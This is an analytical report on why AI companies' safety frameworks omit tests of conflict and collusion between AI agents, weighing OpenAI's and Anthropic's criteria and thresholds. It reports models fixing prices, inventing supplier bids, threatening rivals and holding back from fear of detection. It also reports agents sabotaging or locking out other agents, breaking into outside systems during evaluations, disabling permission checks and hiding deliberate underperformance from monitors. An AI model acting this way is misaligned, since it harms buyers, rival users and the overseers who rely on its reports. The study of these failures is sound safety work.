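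**Claude Opus 4.8.** Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports that Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview showed the same kinds of deceptive and power-seeking behavior as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than those models, and it showed none of the other behavior. In one run it raised the price of its main drinks by about 34% after an agreement. It also often threatened a price war against agents that undercut the agreed price. When it declined to do something unethical, it usually seemed worried about being caught, whereas Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had given ethical reasons.

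Opus 4.8 was also worse at business than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers, and it lost to both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. Anthropic has linked the earlier cartels partly to training that made models harder to exploit, which suggests the better conduct and the worse results may have the same cause.

Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in five Arena runs in June and finished last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. In one run, Fable 5 rejected price fixing as unethical and illegal, then later considered presenting it as "market stabilization".

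Five runs is a small sample. In other business simulations, Andon Labs found cartels in 9 of 12 runs with Fable 5 and 4 of 12 with Opus 4.8. Even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 had more opportunities to collude because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but the share of its emails about coordinating with rivals was also higher.

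In a vending test in July, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and after the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by the blogger Reece (2026). Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

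Press accounts disagree about who won the Arena competition. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) and TechRepublic both report that Opus 5 won with a balance of $11,182. TechFeed attributes that figure to the single-agent test and puts Sol first in the Arena with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechFeed's version is more plausible because the $11,182 is an average over five runs, which is how Andon Labs scores the single-agent test.

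### The same model can do well and badly

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. In Anthropic's backend experiment, Mythos 5 was the best at making peace. In the Arena, Fable 5 was the only model to propose cartels. The two tests differ in many ways, including the instructions, so they don't show what caused the different results. But a truce and a cartel require some of the same skills. To make either, an agent has to see what its rivals want, propose terms they will accept and trust them to keep the deal. The two differ in whether the people affected would want the agreement.

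This makes "more cooperative" a poor description of a safe model. GPT-5.5 refused every cartel in the five June runs, but one can't infer from this whether it would accept or refuse a truce over a shared backend. An evaluator would have to measure the two behaviors separately and decide for each test whose interests count.

### What the system cards include

Anderson found only Vending-Bench Arena and the basic group tests for Opus 5. Anthropic's system cards mostly support this count, but it leaves out a few things.

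The tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, measure teamwork. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, a team of ten copies answered 93.6% correctly, 3.1 percentage points more than the best single agent. The team was also almost six times as fast as a single agent with a budget of 10 million tokens. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program without seeing its source code, a team of five reached a given score in less than half the time. In both cases, the gain in speed required more tokens.

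In each team, one agent leads or hands out work to helpers, and all the agents have the same goal. A poor result would mean the team was wasting its users' money. It would not show whether Opus 5 sabotages a competitor, so these are not cooperation evaluations in the sense used here. Such tests were not new in July, since Anthropic's February card for Opus 4.6 included team versions of two search tests.

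Anderson's count also omits part of Anthropic's automated behavioral audit. In about 3,200 sessions, an investigator model puts Opus 5 into situations that might bring out bad behavior, and a judge model scores the results on several dozen criteria. One is whether Opus 5 cooperates when a prompt that seems to come from another AI asks for help undermining a safety measure or copying its weights to an unauthorized server. This is a limited test for collusion because it measures the response to a request, not how two agents with their own goals would behave over time.

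Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the alignment section with internal discussions. The model recommended that Anthropic acknowledge how little the audit covered multi-agent settings. It also pointed to early signs that Opus 5 could pass on claims from its helper agents without checking them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and said it planned to include multi-agent settings in future.

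Six days after Anderson's post, Anthropic published another card, the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Its contents list includes ProgramBench with teams of agents and a new section on possible blind spots in the audit, but no test of conduct toward rival agents. The summary does report, however, that monitoring inside the company found that Mythos 5.1 had, in very rare cases, started helper agents with their permission checks turned off.

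Anthropic's system cards have not covered Vending-Bench consistently. The card for Opus 4.6 discussed what the model did to other players, as part of the alignment assessment. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 also has a section on Vending-Bench, where Anthropic later corrected the effort setting reported as producing the best performance. The tables of contents for the Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 cards don't list the test. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic describes the model as its most aligned to date on the automated audit, but readers had to learn from other sources that the model had joined in fixing prices.

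The table below places the main tests on the scale of adoption.

| Test | What it measures | Degree of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| GovSim and the crisis simulations | Conflict | 1: published by outside researchers |
| Backend experiment | Conflict | 2: run by Anthropic as research |
| Pricing experiment | Collusion | 2: run by Anthropic as research |
| Vending-Bench Arena, Opus 4.6 | Collusion, deception and exploitation of rivals | 3: in the system card |
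| Vending-Bench Arena, Opus 5 | Collusion and broken agreements | 1: published by Andon Labs |
| Requests from another AI to undermine safety | Collusion | 3: in the Opus 5 system card |
| Team search and programming | Teamwork toward a shared goal | 3, but not a cooperation evaluation |

Anthropic reported the Arena result for Opus 4.6 but was free to drop the evaluation afterward. The result led to advice for developers but no new safeguard.

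The question about requests from another AI may have been slightly more relevant to the framework than the others. An alarming rate of collusion with other AIs could influence how Anthropic judges the risk of misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which its policy covers. But that rate would be one measure among dozens, and Anthropic has not stated a rate at which it would have to act.

### Did cooperation evaluations come too late?

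Timing is a possible alternative to the four explanations set out at the start. Companies drafted the first frameworks in 2023, when the agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested could complete only the easiest tasks. Agents that limited were unlikely to get into a four-hour fight over someone else's work. Most of the evidence also came later: the crisis simulations of Rivera and colleagues in 2024, the first of the Arena results described here in February 2026, and Anthropic's own experiments that August. Even then, Anthropic described true multi-agent systems as "still in their infancy".

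The rarity of interaction between agents explains the first drafts well, but it explains the later ones less well, because companies also meant the frameworks to cover dangers that had not yet arrived. Google DeepMind included machine-learning research among its critical capabilities in May 2024, when models were far from being able to replace its researchers. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for self-replication when the best agents failed at it. Either company could have described a dangerous level of conflict or collusion between agents in the same way, before agents commonly interacted.

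Anthropic also had some evidence when it revised its policy. It reported Opus 4.6's price fixing in February 2026, but the version of the policy that took effect in July still had no threshold for conduct between agents. The company may have thought that price fixing in a vending machine simulation was too far from a catastrophe to matter. That would be a sensible reason to omit a threshold, but it concerns the severity of the harm, and waiting for more capable agents would not be enough to remove it. Someone would also have to describe how conflicts between those agents might lead to a catastrophe.

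Companies may be waiting for more experience with interacting AI agents before they decide which conflicts are dangerous enough to include in their safety frameworks. This weaker version of the timing explanation is harder to rule out. Biosecurity and cybersecurity had specialists, known attackers and decades of past cases before language models existed, so companies could borrow threat models from those fields. But researchers have had little time to study what happens when thousands of agents with different owners share a market or a codebase.

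## Misuse threat models as an explanation

Companies test for most dangerous capabilities because somebody might use them to do harm. That suggests a simple explanation for why cooperation evaluations are missing from the frameworks:

1. A company adds a risk to its framework only if it can name a pathway from a model to severe harm.
2. Misuse provides such a pathway. For example, someone wants to release a virus but lacks the laboratory skills, and the model supplies them.
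3. Conflict between agents provides no such pathway, because it involves no attacker, no weapon and no missing skill.
4. So companies added misuse risks and left conflict out.

OpenAI has published its criteria for including a risk, so readers can check these premises for at least one company. Meta's framework partly informed those criteria, but other companies may choose risks differently.

### OpenAI's five criteria

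The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two lists of risks. The *Tracked Categories* are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI measures these each time it releases a model that the framework covers, and it prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. The *Research Categories*, which could contribute to severe harm but do not yet qualify for tracking, are nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), and undermining safeguards.

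OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

1. *Plausible*: it is possible to identify a causal pathway to severe harm, enabled by frontier AI.
2. *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe*: a plausible threat model leads to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
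4. *Net new*: nobody could bring about the outcome as described, including its scale, its cost and the type of attacker, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Whether a biological attack counts as a new outcome depends on how it is described. Trained specialists could make known biological weapons before 2021, so an attack is not new in itself. OpenAI's threshold concerns novices, people with only basic technical training, who could not have made these weapons without help.

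None of the criteria requires an attacker, and OpenAI accepts that a new risk may call for significant safeguards even if the harm has never happened.

Attackers matter more in how OpenAI runs its tests, which try to elicit everything the adversary in its threat model could get from an AI system. Like the self-replication tests of Kinniment and colleagues, these tests are better suited to assessing misuse than conflict between ordinary agents.

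### Two conflict risks against the criteria

Suppose two nuclear-armed governments are in a standoff, and each uses a model to interpret the other's moves and suggest responses. Both models tend to recommend force, and each side's response looks to the other like preparation for an attack.

Or suppose several companies' agents manage parts of the same cloud service under incompatible instructions. Each agent treats the others as intruders, deletes their accounts and kills their processes, until the service fails and everything that depends on it stops.

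OpenAI does not appear to have published an assessment of either risk, so the verdicts in this table are judgments based on the wording of the criteria.

| Criterion | Escalation in a military crisis | Sabotage on shared infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes | Unclear |
| Measurable | Fails for now | Unclear |
| Severe | Passes | Unclear |
| Net new | Unclear | Probably passes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Passes | Unclear |

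**Escalation.** The crisis case meets the plausibility criterion, which requires only an identifiable pathway, and this one is easy to identify. Its likelihood is a separate question. The simulations by Rivera and Payne are evidence that models choose to escalate, but no official in those games had to decide whether to take the advice. Officials can reject advice to escalate, as President Kennedy did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 when he chose a naval blockade over the air strikes American military chiefs urged.

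That history also makes it harder to call the risk net new, since leaders could get aggressive advice long before 2021. The risk would be new if it were described more narrowly, as a war that starts because copies of one model advised both sides faster than their staffs could check the advice. OpenAI describes the biological risk just as narrowly, so an advocate could reasonably do the same here, but would still need evidence that such a war would not have started without the model's advice.

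Measurement is the biggest obstacle. OpenAI wants capability tests that closely track the potential for harm, but the danger in a crisis depends largely on what a model tends to recommend. A model that is better at strategy might give safer advice, and its higher capability score would then mean less danger.

**Sabotage.** Anthropic's backend experiment showed that agents with incompatible instructions do attack one another, which is the start of the sabotage pathway. Nobody has shown how such attacks would lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The agents would probably have to disable something on the scale of a major cloud provider or a national power grid, and keep it disabled. People would feel such an outage immediately, but much of the damage would build up over days, and in that time operators could cut off the agents and restore the system from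 backups.

Sabotage between agents is a newer risk than bad advice in a crisis, and easier to measure. Hackers could cause large outages in 2021, but agents with legitimate access could not have improvised attacks on one another. Evaluators can count lockouts and deleted files, and OpenAI already tests the hacking skills that the agents would use. Those tests do not measure how readily an agent uses its skills against a rival.

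The misuse explanation therefore fits sabotage better than it fits escalation. Sabotage lacks a convincing pathway to severe harm, as the third premise predicts. Escalation in a crisis has such a pathway, and its main difficulty is measurement.

OpenAI's high bar for severity can't be the whole reason it left out sabotage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a level that sabotage could reach much more easily. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but has no category for conflict between agents. Its definition of loss of control might include some sabotage, since it covers autonomous conduct that would count as extortion or theft if a person did it. But OpenAI wrote the framework to explain how it complies with laws in California and the European Union, so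 the list of categories may partly reflect what lawmakers wanted.

### Risks without an attacker

AI self-improvement is one of OpenAI's Tracked Categories, although it requires no misuse. A model reaches the "High" threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it makes AI progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months.

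OpenAI worries that such progress could produce new abilities and risks faster than people can identify and control them. It calls the consequences "hard-to-predict" and can't say exactly what would go wrong, so this pathway is less specific than the one for a virus. If it still meets the plausibility criterion, missing details don't obviously rule out the sabotage case.

OpenAI's High level gives the misuse explanation some support, because the only safeguard required there is stronger security, which mainly protects against human thieves. But at the Critical level, OpenAI must stop development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and one of the dangers it names is people losing control of the AI system itself. The category also has practical effects. GPT-6 Astra did not reach the High threshold in September 2026, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did in November, according to EconoTimes'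 *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

When OpenAI split up its "model autonomy" category in 2025, it kept tracking self-improvement but not autonomous replication. Neither risk requires an attacker, so misuse can't explain the different treatment. OpenAI said the threat models for replication were not mature enough for the scrutiny that tracked risks receive.

Misaligned AI is another risk without an attacker. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for it. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no separate category for it, but at the High cyber level it requires safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses a model on a large scale internally. A model that could break out of its test environment or switch off monitoring would make it harder for OpenAI to detect any other risk.

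*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 version, welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal use. But the post called the proposed safeguards inadequate and said the framework did not commit OpenAI to much, because it did not specify how confident the company had to be that the safeguards worked.

OpenAI's commitments became more concrete in 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation. When the company designated Astra Critical, it identified two pathways to severe cyber harm: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorized actions itself. To test for unauthorized actions, it gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the break-in and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without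 its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and that Astra never did.

This was a test of propensity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes alignment evaluations that can block a model from internal use, so tests of a model's behavior can have direct consequences at OpenAI even when nobody is misusing the model. In this case, OpenAI introduced them as safeguards for a model with a dangerous capability and did not give them their own threshold. The company later added a warning to the card that observing no failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings, partly because models can recognize tests.

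OpenAI now groups its safeguards by whether they protect against a malicious user or a misaligned model. Agents can come into conflict without either, for example when two well-meaning users give them reasonable instructions that can't both be carried out. If one agent deletes the other's account, OpenAI could call that misaligned, since nobody asked for it. It would be harder to apply the word to two military advisers that each give their own government the forceful advice it requested. The misuse explanation therefore has to be broadened to say that OpenAI's threat models concern a dangerous person or a single dangerous model, and not conflict that involves neither.

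### Nuclear weapons

A risk can involve both an attacker and a weapon and still not be on OpenAI's tracked list. Someone who asks a model for help building a nuclear weapon is clearly misusing it, and the result could easily meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI tracked nuclear and radiological threats in 2023 but moved them from the tracked list to its Research Categories in 2025.

OpenAI gave two reasons for removing nuclear weapons from its list of tracked risks. Building one requires fissile material and specialized equipment, which a model cannot supply, so this kind of misuse is less plausible. Much of the necessary knowledge is also classified, so OpenAI cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting, which makes a model's contribution harder to measure. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons and tests whether they do.

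Misuse is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for tracking, although it may help. Two of OpenAI's three Tracked Categories involve misuse, while only one of its five Research Categories is mainly about misuse. With only eight categories, this is weak evidence that OpenAI favors tracking misuse risks. Measurability seems to matter at least as much. OpenAI tracks self-improvement, which involves no attacker, and can measure it by comparing a model's work with that of its own researchers. Nuclear risk remains a Research Category even though the attacker is familiar, and it is hard to test.

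### Collusion as a threat to safeguards

The Research Category "Undermining Safeguards" includes collusion with oversight models. If an oversight model detected dangerous behavior and did not report it, the people relying on it would not find out.

If a model has High or Critical capabilities in any Tracked Category, OpenAI's argument that its safeguards are sufficient would have to account for the test results. Evidence of collusion could therefore lead to stronger safeguards, although the framework lists this only as a potential response. This kind of collusion is thus at degree 4 on the scale of adoption and could reach degree 5.

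The Astra system card includes related tests in which OpenAI told Astra to answer questions wrongly on purpose and hide what it was doing. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases on one set of questions. The same monitor caught nearly 100% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests measure evasion, in which the monitor misses the problem. A test for collusion would also have to check whether a monitor that detected the problem would report it.

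Collusion between a model and its monitor is relevant to the framework because it could disable protections against risks that OpenAI already tracks. Price fixing between sellers' agents would not disable those protections, and neither would most conflicts over a shared backend. OpenAI put the card's section on unintended communication between agents in the alignment chapter, separate from the Preparedness results.

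### Would a broader framework bind anyone?

OpenAI's criteria are easiest to meet for risks that experts already know how to describe and test. A company may not fund research on a risk it does not track, and without that research the risk may never qualify for tracking.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post by the blogger thezvi, similarly objected after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, arguing that a preparedness framework is meant to track and evaluate risks long before they become problems. The objection is stronger for conflict between agents, because useful evidence may arrive only after companies have deployed many agents.

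A defender of the criteria could reply that a framework covering every risk would not constrain companies in practice. Crossing a threshold can disrupt a company's work. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and the early results on Astra, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until August 28. If dozens of speculative risks could cause similar disruption, a company would probably weaken the required responses or ignore them. OpenAI made a similar argument when it explained that it set a high bar for severity so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It handles many lesser harms through other safety work.

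This is a good reason to keep the tracked list short, but it doesn't explain why conflict is missing from the Research Categories, where inclusion requires much less of OpenAI. For those, OpenAI commits to developing threat models, improving measurement, and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. A risk can qualify without meeting the five criteria, as long as it could cause or contribute to severe harm. Escalation in a military crisis seems to meet that condition, and sabotage on shared infrastructure might. Both depend partly on propensity, but that wouldn't rule them out, because two existing Research Categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, explicitly include propensity.

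OpenAI may have judged conflict too unlikely, thought of it as ordinary alignment research, or not considered it in April 2025, before most of the experiments described earlier. The criteria are consistent with all three explanations.

### The unfinished rewrite

The 2025 version was due for replacement by the summer of 2026. OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached a Critical level, but Astra reached one while the company was still working on the new version. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that most of the existing framework dated from 2023. OpenAI added the five criteria in 2025.

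OpenAI appears not to have published a finished rewrite by early December. The contents of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still list the same three Tracked Categories. OpenAI wants the rewrite to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment, and to better reflect "the environments in which [future models] operate". A growing number of models will operate alongside agents working for somebody else.

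## Thresholds that require safeguards, and whether a cooperation score can have one

Measurement was the main obstacle to tracking military escalation under OpenAI's criteria. The second explanation for the missing cooperation evaluations is that this problem applies to cooperation in general, and nobody knows how to turn a cooperation score into a threshold that requires a safeguard.

### If the model can do X, then do Y

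Most frameworks are built on the rule that if a model can do X, the company must do Y. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists each X beside its Y in a four-row table. The second row concerns new chemical and biological weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

The threshold is met if a well-funded team could use the model to design and deploy such a weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, and it estimates that there are perhaps a few hundred suitable specialists.

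If this threshold is reached, Anthropic will extend its existing protections against known weapons, such as filters and access controls, to a wider range of requests. It will also identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers on detecting them early.

The rule works here because the test score rises with the risk. The more of a specialist's work a model can do, the fewer specialists a weapons team has to find. It is defensible to set the threshold where the model can replace one of those few hundred specialists, because a team that still needs one will probably be stuck. Anthropic can also apply a safeguard by itself, because it runs the model and can block the requests.

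A cooperation score would need the same three things: a consistent relationship to risk, a threshold the company can justify, and a safeguard the company controls.

### A cooperative model that is easy to exploit

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets nothing.

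Model A cooperates 90% of the time, whoever its partner is. Model B plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying its partner's last move. The evaluator pairs each model with equal numbers of partners that always cooperate and partners that always defect.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with constant cooperators | 90% | 100% |
| Cooperation with constant defectors | 90% | 10% |
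| Overall cooperation score | 90% | 55% |
| What a defector earns per round | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| What the model earns per round from a defector | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| What a constant cooperator earns per round | 2.7 | 3.0 |

A defector facing A gets 5 points in nine rounds out of ten, on average, and 1 point in the other, for an average of (9 × 5 + 1) / 10 = 4.6. A defector facing B gets 5 points once and then 1 point nine times, for an average of (5 + 9 × 1) / 10 = 1.4. A hostile agent would therefore score more against A, even though A has the much higher cooperation score. A also treats cooperative partners worse than B does, since it defects against them in a tenth of its rounds and B never does.

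An evaluator could also reverse the ranking just by choosing more partners that always cooperate. If such partners make up a share *p* of the total, B's score is 0.1 + 0.9*p*, which is higher than A's once *p* exceeds eight-ninths.

B also has a weakness. If two copies of B play each other and one defects by mistake, they take turns punishing each other from then on, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. So a developer could not simply treat a low cooperation score as safe. But a developer that required a score of at least 80% would approve A and reject B without a good reason to prefer that outcome.

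### What GT-HarmBench found

Real agents don't play for points, and models might behave better when the stakes look serious. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,535 dangerous scenarios. GPT-5.1 classified 604 of the 1,612 risks in an MIT database of AI risks as involving several parties whose choices affect one another, then wrote scenarios based on six classic two-player games. In one scenario, a defense minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same decision.

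Each of 15 models played both sides of every scenario, making one choice per side without any communication. A model succeeded if its two choices together produced the greatest total benefit. On average, the models succeeded in 61% of cases, ranging from 33% for Qwen3 30B to 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. The average was 47% in the prisoner's dilemmas and 77% in games of Chicken, where both sides suffer a disaster if neither gives way.

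These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The more lasting result is that the scores did not clearly rise or fall with general ability. GPT-4o, already an old model at the time, scored 76%, while GPT-5.2 scored 63%. A company therefore can't use a model's general ability as a rough guide to how it will treat other agents, and would have to test for this separately.

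When Cobben and colleagues ran 13 of the models five times on a sample of scenarios, the overall score typically moved by only 1.6 percentage points. Changes in presentation mattered much more. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered success in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken by 10.6 points on average. The drop was 15 to 30 points for several models, including the GPT-5 family, while others, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, hardly changed. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models chose mutual betrayal in about 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas. In games where the players only had to pick the same option, shuffling the options lowered scores by 10.5 points on average, but by only 3 to 6 points for the more advanced models.

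A company could get a repeatable score by fixing the wording in advance. But it would then need a reason to think the wording resembled the situations its agents will meet, and a 10-point difference could easily determine whether a model passed.

GT-HarmBench also can't measure the main difference between models A and B, which is how they respond to betrayal, because each side makes only one choice. Tit for tat begins by cooperating, so B would score 100% in these prisoner's dilemmas. A would score 81%, because both of its choices have to be cooperative (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). One result hints that this difference matters. When the researchers paired different models with each other, scores fell by an average of 6 points, and most of that loss fell on the most cooperative models.

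Companies are not indifferent to this kind of measurement. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, is among the funders of the research.

### Where the line would go

These results don't suggest a natural place for a threshold. Weapons evaluations use people without a model as their baseline. The obvious baseline for cooperation is human behavior, and the average of 47% is close to it, since people in laboratory prisoner's dilemmas cooperate roughly half the time. But matching that baseline is not very reassuring, because people with ordinary human tendencies have also started arms races and price wars.

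Anthropic has nonetheless adopted thresholds that were hard to define. In 2023 it set one for self-replication. A year later it downgraded that threshold and decided that the abilities it had first chosen did not call for stronger safeguards. It explained that it had partly wanted to have *some* threshold while it learned more about the threats.

A more recent case is the threshold for automated research, which would be met if the pace of progress doubled. Anthropic defines this as two normal years of progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a doubled year. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July 2026, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

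The threshold was still hard to apply. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's private figures and calculated that progress was already 1.97 times as fast, just under the threshold of 2. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. On November 9, Anthropic published a system card in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model did not meet the threshold. The next day, it disclosed in an amended prospectus that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models.

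The lack of a precise line is therefore not enough reason to keep cooperation out of a framework. A bigger problem is that it's unclear whether a higher or lower cooperation score is more dangerous, and more careful measurement would not settle this. The automated research threshold doesn't have this problem, because faster progress is clearly more dangerous: it leaves less time to notice and control new risks.

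### Safeguards that can backfire

If a model did badly on a cooperation test, its developer would probably try to retrain it first. Anthropic's experience shows why retraining is harder than it sounds. According to Anderson, the company attributed Claude's lies, cartels and threats in Vending-Bench Arena to business-specific training and to training meant to help it resist adversarial agents. Anthropic left out both when it trained Opus 4.8, and Anderson reports that the behavior disappeared.

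"Disappeared" is too strong, since Opus 4.8 still fixed prices at times. The evidence also doesn't show how much each kind of training contributed, because Anthropic removed both at once and successive models differ in other ways. But the pattern is plausible, since a model rewarded for not being cheated may learn to see other agents as opponents, and a model without that training may be easier to cheat, as Opus 4.8 was.

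Anderson is also concerned that an agent that has learned to resist outside pressure may hold more tightly to its current goal, which could make it less willing to accept correction from the people in charge of it. If a developer adds an AI grader to penalize cartels while the task still rewards them, the model has a reason to collude less visibly.

This trade-off between cooperating and resisting exploitation is less severe for an agent that can adjust to its partner. Model B protects itself against defectors without harming cooperators. But this is easy for B because it sees exactly what its partner did in the last round. An agent in a real market has to work out who is honest from incomplete and possibly false information, and many current models do this poorly.

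People don't rely only on their own judgment for this either. Anthropic points out that concern for reputation deters manipulation, that courts discount testimony from interested parties, and that dissenters can be heard through peer review. AI agents mostly have no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to, so some of the best safeguards may be institutions that no developer can build alone.

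Cobben and colleagues tested simple versions of such institutions. They told six models that the players could exchange messages, make contracts, agree on penalties, pay each other, or take private recommendations from a trusted mediator. All five arrangements raised the average score, and the gains ranged from 3 percentage points for contracts to 31 for the mediator. But the researchers only described these arrangements in the prompt, so the results show how models respond to being told about a mediator, not how well a real one would work.

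Some of the changes also made outcomes worse in the most dangerous games. In Chicken, mutual disasters rose from 6% of cases to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. Models that learned the other side would give way often chose not to give way themselves.

A developer could run a mediator for agents on its own platform, but it couldn't make another company's agents use it. By comparison, a filter on weapons requests works on the developer's own model whatever other companies do. A general cooperation score is therefore hard to match with safeguards too, but because developers have some options, this is a smaller problem than the score's relationship to risk.

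### Testing narrower properties

Advocates of cooperation research have noticed these problems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that testing models on more prisoner's dilemmas is unlikely to help. The games are too simple to predict behavior in complex settings, and models have probably read about them in training. A weak agent may also look cooperative only because it is bad at pursuing its own goal, which would give false reassurance about a stronger successor.

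The alternative is to break cooperativeness down into properties and test each one in many different tasks. The foundation lists 27 properties, including whether an agent keeps commitments even at a cost to itself, whether it can use threats effectively, and how easily others can exploit it. Researchers would have to measure how far an agent has each property and find out how that property affects the outcome when agents interact. GovSim provides an early example of the second task. Agents managed shared resources more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everybody acted as they did.

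The Cooperative AI Foundation does not claim that the properties on its list are good or bad in themselves, because their value depends on an agent's other properties and on where people use the agent. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its vending rivals and then undercut it. It would fail a test of whether agents keep their word, but buyers benefited from the broken promise. A threshold for keeping agreements would have to exclude agreements that harm outsiders, such as price-fixing deals.

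Standing down is a better candidate for a threshold. In a setting like Anthropic's backend experiment, an evaluator could count how often an agent disables another agent that it has no authority to remove. Here a higher number does mean more risk. Cases where the other agent is an actual attacker shouldn't count, but the evaluator can design the test without one. The developer also has safeguards it can apply, such as withholding administrator rights from its agents or requiring a person to approve any change to another user's access.

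Setting the threshold would still take some judgment, but statistics can help. If an agent gets through *n* independent runs without locking anyone out, an evaluator can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Anthropic's 120 runs per model could at best have shown that the rate was under 2.5%, and showing that it was under 1% would take about 300 runs without a lockout. A 1% rate might be tolerable for agents that share a test server but far too high for agents that manage a hospital's records.

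The foundation admits that the results of this approach could depend heavily on how researchers define each property, and that researchers might overlook an important one. It would therefore still simulate whole scenarios to check whether agents with known properties behave together as predicted. It also warns that the tendencies of current models come mostly from training to be helpful and harmless, and may reveal little about future agents trained for other purposes. This is a serious problem for research that tries to predict how future agents will behave, but a smaller one for a safety framework, because a company can repeat its tests on each new model.

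The threshold explanation is therefore convincing for a general cooperation score but not for every conflict evaluation. A test that counts unauthorized lockouts could meet all three requirements of the if-then rule. But it lacks a demonstrated connection to catastrophe, which was also the main weakness of the sabotage case under OpenAI's criteria.

### From fixed levels to arguments

The explanation also assumes that frameworks still depend on fixed thresholds with fixed safeguards. Anthropic has been moving away from that approach for some time.

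In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still included the numbered safety levels and the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI, Anthropic saw that this arrangement gave it a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause. A cooperation score that shifts by 10 points with the wording of the test would have strengthened that incentive.

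Anthropic made its tests less rigid in October 2024, when it stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance and began requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Version 3 of its framework, released in February 2026, applied the same approach to safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that listing specific controls for future models was too rigid, and that it could not yet say in detail which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It now recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that its models will not cause a particular catastrophe, and leaves the choice of evidence to the developer.

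Version 3 also separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. In the row on new weapons, the industry recommendation would probably require security that could keep a hostile state from stealing the model's weights, but Anthropic doesn't promise this in its own plan. Anthropic commits to delaying its own work until it can make a strong argument, but only in certain situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it.

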